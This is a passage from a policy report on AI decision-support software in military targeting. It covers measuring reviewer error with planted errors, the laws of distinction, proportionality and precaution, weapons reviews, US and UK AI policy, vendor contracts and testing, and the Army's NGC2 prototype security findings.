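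The useful measures are the share of wrong files a reviewer stops and the share of sound files they stop. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes a similar test for civilian systems, which checks whether people use good advice and reject bad advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the task as signal detection, a statistical method that separates a reviewer's skill from their caution. Its usual measure of skill, *d′*, is *z*(share of wrong files stopped) − *z*(share of sound files stopped), where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The following example compares two invented reviewers, each given 1,000 files, 40 of them wrong.

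| | Wrong files stopped | Sound files stopped | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 26 (65%) | 48 (5%) | 2.0 |
| Reviewer B | 34 (85%) | 192 (20%) | 1.9 |

Reviewer B catches more errors because B is more suspicious, but is no better at telling wrong files from sound ones. A commander may still prefer B if the unit has time to recheck 192 sound files. Beck and colleagues found a similar pattern among people sceptical of AI, who caught more errors than its admirers and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures.

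### Planting errors to see who finds them

To calculate these rates, someone has to know which files are wrong. A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place in a test or exercise to measure how often reviewers find it.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners get little practice and almost no feedback, and that people miss rare things more often. The system usually plants images in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the image.

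*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so scores on planted images give some indication of how well a screener detects real items. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so their scores overstated how many real threats they would catch.

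A targeting centre could test its reviewers by planting errors such as a merged identity, an old image with a new date, a source counted twice, or a summary that drops the word "possibly". Testers should use several kinds of error and report the results for each separately. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen, and planted extra ones with feedback. The students got better at finding the planted letters, but not at finding a letter that was never planted. Reviewers who see only planted coordinate errors may likewise get better at checking coordinates without getting better at finding other errors.

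The errors must also include some that reviewers can find only by looking outside the system. With the invented rates used earlier, a reviewer who catches 42 per cent of all errors would score 60 per cent on a test that included only errors visible on the screen. Testers should also include files they know to be sound. Without them, as with the airport data, nobody can calculate how often reviewers reject good files.

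Planting a false target in a live system is dangerous because someone might attack it. Exercises and archived target lists are safer places to start. If a unit does plant errors during operations, the software must block the files containing them from leaving review, and someone outside the reviewing team should keep the list of planted errors. The responsible AI officer whom CSET recommends for each unit would be a good person to keep it.

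### Reading the score

Suppose testers plant 40 errors and reviewers find 26. The detection rate is 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 50 to 78 per cent. If the reviewers find 31 of 40 the following month, the rate rises to 78 per cent, but chance could easily explain the difference. The testers would need roughly 350 planted errors to narrow the margin to about five points either way.

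Judging individuals takes longer than judging a team. If testers planted errors at the airports' highest rate, 4 per cent of 1,000 daily nominations, the team's 20 reviewers would see 40 a day, or two each. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better. At two errors a day, a reviewer would take 50 working days to see 100. They also found that decisions with consequences for a screener required more images, and that the number needed grew as average scores rose over the years, because nearly everyone was finding the easy ones.

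The score can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If reviewers found 65 per cent of the planted errors and also reported 13 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and they missed about seven. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the total could be between 17 and 26. The estimate holds only if the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones.

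### From the exercise to the war

Reviewers who score well in an exercise may do worse in a real campaign. In an exercise they know that someone has planted errors, so they look harder. Testers also usually plant many errors to get a usable measurement, whereas wrong files may be rarer in war and therefore easier to miss. Finally, an exercise includes only the mistakes its designers thought of, and an enemy who disguises a launcher or makes a clinic look like a headquarters may cause others.

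Exercises are weakest at testing whether people will use their authority to stop a case. An analyst who rejects a planted error loses nothing and may earn praise. On the first night of a war, the same analyst may have to delay a strike that a general wants within the hour. Testers can imitate some of this pressure by having a senior officer push for approval, but participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

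During a campaign, the unit can take a random sample of approved files each day and give them to people who have not seen the labels or the first reviewers' notes. These reviewers need to search outside the system, and should do so before the strike wherever there is time. If they find three wrong files in a sample of 100, the true error rate could be from about 1 to 8.5 per cent, or about 10 to 85 wrong targets on a list of 1,000.

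## Legal checks before an attack

A commander who knows that about three in every hundred approved files are wrong must still decide whether a particular strike is lawful. The law of armed conflict gives that decision to the people who plan and approve attacks, whatever software they use. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains largely the same duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, has published a numbered list of the customary rules. The United States disputes parts of the list but accepts the three basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

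### What the approving officer must decide

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So a building does not qualify in 2026 just because it housed a naval unit in 2013.

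The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders judge both before the attack, so the death toll alone does not show whether the decision was lawful.

Article 57 sets out the duties known as precautions. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as a hospital does. They must choose weapons and timing that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The ICRC lists the customary duty to verify as Rule 16.

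Many states define "feasible" as practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. Staff preparing a list of fixed sites before a planned war can check far more than a crew under fire can, which is why the United Nations mission's finding on Minab concerned the steps American forces had failed to take.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies, as a percentage, how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect their own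 troops. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. Since 2023 it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

These presumptions help only if someone doubts that the target is military. The Minab file listed the school as part of a naval base, so a planner who read only the file had no obvious reason to presume that the building was civilian. When the record already contains such an error, civilians depend on the duty to verify that the target is military.

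### What a probability score can settle

A score can help with some of the approving officer's questions, but none of them is only about probability.

| Legal question | What software can supply | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a lawful target? | The likelihood that it is what the file describes | Whether that description meets the legal test today |
| Have staff done everything feasible to verify it? | The sources searched and their dates | Whether a further check was practicable |
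| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | An estimate of who is nearby and what the weapon would do | What the attack would achieve, and whether that justifies the harm |
| Is there a less harmful way? | Other weapons, times and angles of attack | Whether an alternative is practicable and would achieve enough |

Scores are most useful for identification, but the software may be predicting something other than the legal category. If its training labels count civil defence workers as members of an armed group, a well-calibrated score of 95 per cent means the person is 95 per cent likely to fit a category that includes civilians. States also disagree about how far the law allows attacks on members of a group who cook or keep accounts instead of fighting. Whoever labels the training data takes a side in that disagreement, perhaps without knowing it, so a lawyer needs to read the labelling instructions.

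Verification depends on what people did to check the target. Two files might both score 0.9, even though an analyst obtained a new image and spoke to a second source for one and nobody opened the other. Only the unit responsible for the first file can claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target.

The ICRC considers that relying solely on one system's output is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess information from all available sources. It takes this view in its observations on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, published in its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. This reading of the law is influential but does not bind states. The same duty can also favour using software. If a program can compare a target's coordinates with public maps of schools in a few seconds, that check has become feasible, and a force that owns the program will find it hard to justify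 not using it.

A planner must apply the rule on doubt before comparing the military advantage of an attack with the expected civilian deaths. Suppose that software gives a 60 per cent probability that a house is a command post. The remaining 40 per cent chance that it is only a house is substantial doubt on almost any reading, so the planner must presume that it is civilian. Counting 60 per cent of the advantage of destroying a command post and comparing that with the expected deaths would skip this step. The threshold formula given earlier for attacks on suspected fighters cannot replace the rule on doubt either.

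Software cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. An estimate of six civilian deaths may be accurate both for an attack on a headquarters directing an offensive and for an attack on a lorry that the enemy will replace tomorrow, but the first may be lawful when the second is not. A developer could assign a number to the military advantage and have the program compare it with the estimated deaths, but that number would be someone's earlier judgement, possibly based on conditions in a different week of the war.

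An average can also leave out what the commander needs to know. Five expected deaths could mean that five people almost certainly live in the building, or that there is a 5 per cent chance that a hundred displaced people are sheltering in its basement. In the second case, someone could check the basement or ask a local source before the strike.

### Casualty cut-offs

Some forces already use the projected number of civilian deaths to decide who may authorise a strike. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and allies used in the campaign against Islamic State. If the projection falls below this value, an officer may authorise the strike without higher-level approval.

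A cut-off that determines who decides can protect civilians by sending the worst cases to a more senior officer. It becomes dangerous when staff assume that any attack below it is proportionate. Dorsey argues that this encourages commanders to approve calculations without thinking about them, and that software worsens the problem by producing more estimates, faster. The files can show whether this has happened. If files for attacks below the cut-off contain a casualty estimate but no specific military advantage, nobody has documented the comparison the law requires.

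### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a trained and competent commander would have decided in the same conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time. This "reasonable commander" standard protects officers from being judged in hindsight but does not excuse wilful ignorance. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

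The legal assessment of the Minab strike depends on which of two accounts is correct. Bloomberg's sources say planners never saw the 2019 note, in which case a lawyer has to ask whether competent staff would have found it. CNN's sources say commanders saw alerts that their intelligence was years old and approved strikes anyway, which would be much harder to defend.

Dorsey and Bo use the reported Israeli systems as a case study to argue that decision-support software already shapes which targets a force identifies, selects and nominates, and can leave people with little part in decisions that have legal consequences. A commander may then assess the one file on the screen competently without knowing what the software left out. They also argue that governments have regarded such software as fairly harmless because a human still decides.

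Dorsey warns that a casualty estimate staff produce while comparing weapons may anchor the commander's later judgement of proportionality. Commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may also lose the ability to make such assessments themselves. The experiments described earlier make the anchoring concern credible, although they did not test proportionality. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, since the study Dorsey cites is about AI-assisted design.

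Dorsey also goes too far in claiming that the software's data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Machine learning works with probabilities, as the ICRC points out, and can display them. The uncertainty often disappears later, when a designer displays a probability as a green light or a summary leaves out "possibly".

A harder problem is that the standard compares a commander with other commanders. If most of them accept a system's recommendations after a brief look, doing so may begin to count as reasonable. Commanders can reasonably rely on software, as they do on analysts whose work they cannot repeat. But to approve a strike, they need grounds beyond the system's reputation, such as its measured error rate at the current threshold and in the current theatre.

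The ICRC adds that users must be able to understand and challenge an output, have time to deliberate, and be free to disregard it. It warns that when one system merges several analyses into a single recommendation, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the system. It also notes that American military guidance has recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

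### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The rules described so far apply to each attack. Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Whether the quoted phrase covers targeting software is disputed.

Opponents of classifying decision-support software as a means of warfare start from the term's ordinary meaning, since a database does not injure people as a missile does. They add that the same software can support both lawful and unlawful attacks, so a review before purchase would reveal little. They also argue that if everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts and spreadsheets too.

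Supporters of review reply that "means or method" must add something to "weapon". A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities, and a system that helps to choose which 1,000 of 5,000 sites to strike plausibly changes how a force fights. The purpose of Article 36 also supports their view, because a review could find some faults, such as bad training labels, before any attack. Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36, and later examined how such systems relate to humanitarian law in a doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026).

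The argument for legal review is strong for software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm, and weak for software that files reports. Maven does both, so a sensible review would cover particular functions instead of the whole platform. It would have to include the link that sends an approved fire order to the artillery, because there the software is part of how a weapon works. A review also goes out of date if the supplier replaces the language model or a commander lowers the threshold, since the lawyers have not assessed the changed system.

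There is little public evidence of what states do. An Australian instruction from 2005 counted "targeting devices" as weapons for review, which could be read to include software. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy and tends to review only the weapon itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone equipment. The order sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of weapons and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. It does not cover Maven, but it shows that the amount of review a system gets can depend on whether it is classified as a weapon. There appears to be no published Article 36 review of Maven, Lavender or Gospel.

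### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a similar boundary. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing against an adaptive adversary, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that relevant staff can audit. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require new approval.

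The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". People usually cite this exclusion when they say the directive does not cover Maven, which contains no weapon and leaves the decision to attack to a person.

The exclusion is not entirely clear, because the directive's glossary treats a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it identifies, cues or prioritises targets for an operator who then selects them, and Maven performs similar functions. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need to operate. A lawyer could argue that this includes Maven when it sends orders directly to guns. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, but says this would need a new definition. Just Security's *The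 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing ones instead.

Even if the directive covered Maven, the system would probably not need approval from the three officials, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that requirement. The practical benefit would be that the directive requires realistic testing, clear controls and continued monitoring, the areas where the public evidence on Maven is weakest.

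### American policy in 2026

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon set out to create an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it also decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It fell out with Anthropic over this requirement, because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. A supplier that accepts the requirement gives up its own restrictions, so more depends on how carefully the military's lawyers decide what is lawful.

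On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the update would prevent attacks on American troops caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". An update that still excluded systems that are not weapons would leave his question largely unanswered.

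Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for Maven. It ordered a policy on the use of AI in all national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days, neither of which depends on the definition of a weapon. It also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and "associated guidance", which appears to include a framework that had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw it. A military lawyer should find out whether an equivalent rule has replaced it. The new memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders answerable for the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, but does not mention civilians in a country under attack.

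In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text includes more on reducing civilian harm. The text also describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but does not include the ethical guidelines it calls for. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, while the Pentagon's statement describes current practice. The revised text is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

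The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets apply to AI in general, including decision support, and they include testing and real-time monitoring. But they come from a 2021 memo, and the official who led a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, stressed that this was "not a department instruction". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the review surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

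The office responsible for the tenets has little capacity to enforce them. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April.

### The British directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. It covers AI across defence, so it applies to targeting software whether or not the software is classed as a weapon. It turns five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) into requirements for each stage of a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance.

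For decision support, this is a better starting point than the American arrangement. The American directive with specific approval rules mostly covers weapons, and the tenets that cover everything lack the force of an instruction. But JSP 936 is internal policy. It does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum time for reviewing a target, and the ministry can change it without Parliament. There also appears to be no public audit of how well British projects comply, so this comparison covers only the two countries' written policies, not how their forces behave.

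### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law suffices can argue that its duties apply regardless of technology. An attacker must verify a target whether a clerk or a program proposed it. As the tools improve, more checks become feasible, so the law requires more without a new treaty. Specific rules could soon be out of date, or push a force back to using spreadsheets and outdated lists, which has already led to deaths. The known failures also look like breaches of existing duties. If the reports about Minab are right, a commander who took Article 57 seriously would have ordered a new image, and an additional rule would not have helped if the staff disregarded that article.

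People also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The ICRC says that individuals and their commanders remain accountable, and states remain responsible for what their forces do. On this view, the remedy is enforcement and better training, and well-tested software could improve compliance by finding civilians whom tired analysts miss.

Supporters of specific limits reply that the law works poorly when many people each make a small, defensible mistake. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so an analyst who honestly trusts a bad record has probably not committed it. The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If no subordinate committed a crime, the superior is not liable under that doctrine. The state may still owe compensation,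 but individuals have little reason to fear the consequences of approving too quickly.

Scale makes this worse. In an illustrative campaign of 1,000 strikes, 95 per cent of the targets on the list are correct. Each approving officer can argue that their own target was very probably one of these, but the commander who accepted the list knew that about 50 would be wrong. Article 57 applies to that commander too, but no rule specifies how many foreseeable mistakes are too many. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, see the pressure on the law as structural. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that reports from Gaza are hard to reconcile with the claim that decision-support software improves compliance with the law.

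Defenders of existing law can fairly reply to the arithmetic that human staffs also make mistakes, usually at a rate nobody has measured, and that it would be perverse to forbid a list with 50 known errors and allow one with 100 unknown ones. But a force can only make that comparison if it measures both error rates, and the law does not clearly require it to. The law also does not specify what a force must log about a recommendation, and without that record an investigator may be unable to tell whether anyone verified the target. The case for specific rules is strongest for measurement and logging, because such rules would leave distinction and proportionality as they are and make it possible to find out whether a commander had complied.

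## Buying and testing a vendor's system

Until lawmakers require measurement and logging, a force that buys its targeting software has to write both into the contract. If the contract leaves something out, the supplier can later refuse to provide it or charge extra for it, and the buyer may not notice the gap until a strike has gone wrong.

Vendor opacity means that the user cannot inspect, test or reconstruct what a vendor's system did. It has four causes, and a contract can fix some much better than others.

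| Cause | Example | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully explain the model | A language model ranks a warehouse third, and even its developer cannot trace why | Require tests of how the model behaves, but not an explanation |
| The supplier keeps code or data secret | The unit cannot find out who labelled the training images | Give named inspectors access, probably at a price |
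| The user cannot track updates | A new model gives different answers behind the same screen | Require version numbers, notice and the buyer's consent |
| The user cannot obtain logs | An investigator cannot tell which reports the software showed an officer | Require logging from the first day, with a copy for the buyer |

A buyer cannot use a contract to obtain an explanation that the supplier does not have. Access to information the supplier keeps secret is easier to negotiate, but the supplier can grant only the rights it holds. For example, Palantir's platform runs language models from other companies, so a right to inspect Palantir's code does not include a right to inspect those models. Logs need the earliest attention because nobody can later recover a record that the software never made.

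### What to settle before signing

A force can own every report in a vendor's system and still be unable to switch to another system, because its analysts' years of merging records, correcting links and noting doubts may be stored only in the vendor's format. The contract should let the buyer export all of this work, with provenance, and let other companies' software connect through documented interfaces. Once a year, the unit should load an exported sample into another program and count how many links transfer correctly. Otherwise, it may discover a faulty export only when it tries to switch.

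Independent testers need the same version of the system that units use, enough access to run thousands of cases, and the freedom to report bad results to someone outside the programme office. If the supplier can veto publication, it can keep test results from other buyers.

The acceptance test should use local data, for the reasons given earlier about new theatres, and the contract should state the test's size as well as the pass mark. Suppose a contract requires that at least 90 per cent of the vehicles the software flags as launchers really are launchers. The table shows how often software of different quality would pass.

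| True precision | Passes a test of 50 flags | Passes a test of 200 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% of the time | Over 99% |
| 90% | 62% | 56% |
| 85% | 22% | 3% |

With 50 flags, software that falls well short of the requirement still passes more than one test in five. Software that exactly meets the requirement fails about four tests in ten at either test size, so a supplier can reasonably ask for a pass mark slightly below the level it promises. The buyer should choose the test images and keep them secret, because developers can tune software to a test they have seen. Testers also need to count the launchers the software missed, because otherwise it could pass by flagging only the obvious ones.

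One acceptance test is not enough if the software keeps changing. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, promised that the Army's new command-and-control system "will never be finished, by design". That is a sensible way to build software, but it leaves no final version to approve. The contract should list the changes that require notice and a new test, such as a different model, new instructions, new training data or a new data source. Urgent security repairs can be installed first and tested immediately afterwards.

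The retest should compare both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 270 of 300 questions correctly. The new version may still get 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and correct 20 of the old one's mistakes. Staff who learned where the old version was weak will not expect the new mistakes.

The buyer should make sure logs are kept for years. The Minab record had been wrong for a long time before the strike, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings nine months afterward. A supplier that deleted logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence before most investigators knew what to ask for. The buyer should also hold its own copy, because a supplier under investigation has a stake in what the logs show.

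Finally, the contract should require the supplier to help with a handover and give the buyer the instructions and workflows that staff have built on the platform. Otherwise, staff would have to rebuild them for a replacement system.

### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

A US Army prototype shows what can happen when a force adds features before settling access controls and logging. The prototype, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It is separate from Maven, though Palantir works on both. Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build the NGC2 prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

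On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at the Army, wrote in an internal memo that the Army had to treat Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system did not log what they did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

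Security specialists worry about such gaps because an enemy could get in unnoticed. The gaps would also defeat an investigation into a mistaken strike, because if somebody had altered a coordinate, investigators could not have found out who did it or whether it was an accident.

The Army and the companies replied that the memo described an early version. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a news digest, reports that, by his account, the Army resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, but one application still needed work. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in "the Palantir platform". The memo covered the whole system, including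 other companies' applications, so Palantir's reply does not contradict it.

The memo is good evidence that the prototype lacked basic controls and that the Army's own review caught the problem before general use. It is not evidence about the system today. The Army has since required code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews of every application before it enters the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The public replies do not include a test of the logging, but one would be easy to run. A tester could make a few harmless changes under different accounts and see whether someone else can reconstruct them from the log.

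Live firing went ahead without a long period of repair. By 30 September, Anduril was publicising an exercise in Colorado in which soldiers had used the system to fire 26 howitzer missions. It said they fired in seconds, while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Anduril's comparison covered speed but not the accuracy of the target data.

A year later, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the programme. Their *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army's testing command has written detailed evaluations after several exercises. One evaluation, covering January and February 2026, found that the exercise had validated key capabilities but had not tested the communications links under full load. The testers deferred trials with disrupted networks and a review of vulnerabilities until later events. In July, before GAO published its findings,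 the U.S. Army announced in *Army leaders* that the system was "ready to scale".

GAO was less sure that the Army could judge this. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for the effort in fiscal year 2026 and tentatively planned to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. But it had no detailed schedule for which units would receive the system each year after 2027, and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The Defense Department accepted both of GAO's recommendations to fix these gaps. The audit covered planning and cost, so it does not show whether the system's target data is accurate.

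GAO also reports that the Army hired a second supplier, Lockheed Martin, to build a rival prototype. The Army used agreements that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for government contracts. These agreements let it add new technology quickly and reconsider its choices. But they may not include the usual contract protections, so a buyer's lawyers have to check that they cover data, logs and testing.

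The Army's paperwork rated both prototypes low in technical risk. That rating is about whether the supplier can deliver the product, whereas Chiulli's rating was about whether an enemy could break into it. A commander who sees only "low risk" on a briefing slide should find out which risk it refers to.

### Fewer people to do the testing

The right to test a system is of little use without staff to do the testing. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he justified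 the cut by saying a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee testing. Remaining staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

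A letter from members of Congress's armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites more figures from GAO's full report. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes the office oversees from 265 to 173. That is about two programmes for each authorised post before the cut and nearly six after it. Defense One's figure of 94 is lower than 126 because it counts people employed, and some authorised posts were probably vacant. The members also complain that the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. They oppose the cuts, but GAO's findings support their main point.

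The armed services still run most tests themselves, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Decision-support software risks getting no second opinion from anyone outside the programme. Staff feared that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational tests, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route. Anyone relying on the "rigorous testing" that the Pentagon promised for Maven in March would need to know whether the office oversees Maven and, if not, who tests it.

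### Dependence on one supplier

European governments also worry that a supplier's own government may be able to reach their data. The Swiss magazine Republik (2025) filed 59 freedom-of-information requests and found that Palantir had spent seven years trying to sell its software to the Swiss federal authorities. Officials turned the company down immediately at least nine times because they saw no need for the software or feared for their reputation. It got further only with the defence ministry, whose procurement office considered buying the software.

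According to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*, an internal army report then warned that the American government and its intelligence services might gain access to sensitive data, and concluded that the army should look elsewhere. The ministry later called the warning a "precautionary risk assessment", and Swissinfo confirms that no federal or military deal followed. Palantir disputed Republik's coverage and sued the magazine in January 2026 to make it publish a reply, according to Fair Observer's *The Hat in the Square*, an opinion piece that sides with Republik.

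The Swiss report is evidence that a leak is legally possible, not that one has happened. A contract offers little protection, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own country's laws. Storing the data in Switzerland would not fully solve the problem if an American court could still order the company to produce it. Encryption with keys that only the buyer holds protects stored files, but software generally has to decrypt a file to analyse it. Poland has signed a contract for Maven, so it evidently accepts this risk, which may be reasonable for a close American ally even if it would not be for a neutral state.

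The American military does not have this problem, but it can still become dependent on one supplier. In March 2026 the Army combined its purchases of Anduril's commercial products in one contract, which it expects to cut administrative costs and speed up delivery (U.S. Army, 2026). The savings are plausible, but each additional product the Army buys from one company makes it harder to switch to another. Having two suppliers for NGC2 gives the Army more bargaining power if a division can move its data from one company's software to the other's.

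A buyer can also come to depend on the vendor's expertise. The Los Angeles Times reports that several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, and that some of them have high-level clearances and work inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. Vendor staff on site can repair faults quickly, but they may be the only people who understand how the system works, so the buyer needs enough trained staff of its own to question what they say.

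### Who answers for bad data

After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data underlying Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts broadly supported this, telling Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. But they added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may never have seen the contract terms that made them responsible for doing so.

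Palantir's position is reasonable for the false entry about the school, since government analysts maintained the database and the company could not have known what stood in Minab. It is much weaker for faults that arise inside the platform. Each party should be responsible for the parts of the system it controls, and a contract could divide responsibility that way.

| Fault | Who should answer for it |
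|---|---|
| An official database contains an old entry | The agency that maintains it |
| A warning in that database does not reach the officer's screen | Whoever built and tested the connection |
| The software merges two men into one record | The supplier for the error rate, and the unit for the threshold it chose |
| A summary drops the word "possibly" | The supplier of the summarising tool, and the reviewer who did not open the report |
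| An officer approves a target despite a visible warning | The officer and the commander who set the pace |

After the strike, Palantir added a rechecking function to Maven that comes close to the task the company had said was not its own. This makes it more urgent to settle this division of responsibility. If the function misses an error, the supplier can still say data quality is the government's job, while users can say they relied on the check. The contract should state what the function examines and how often it must succeed on a test. None of this changes the state's responsibility under the law of armed conflict.

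### What Anthropic could and could not limit

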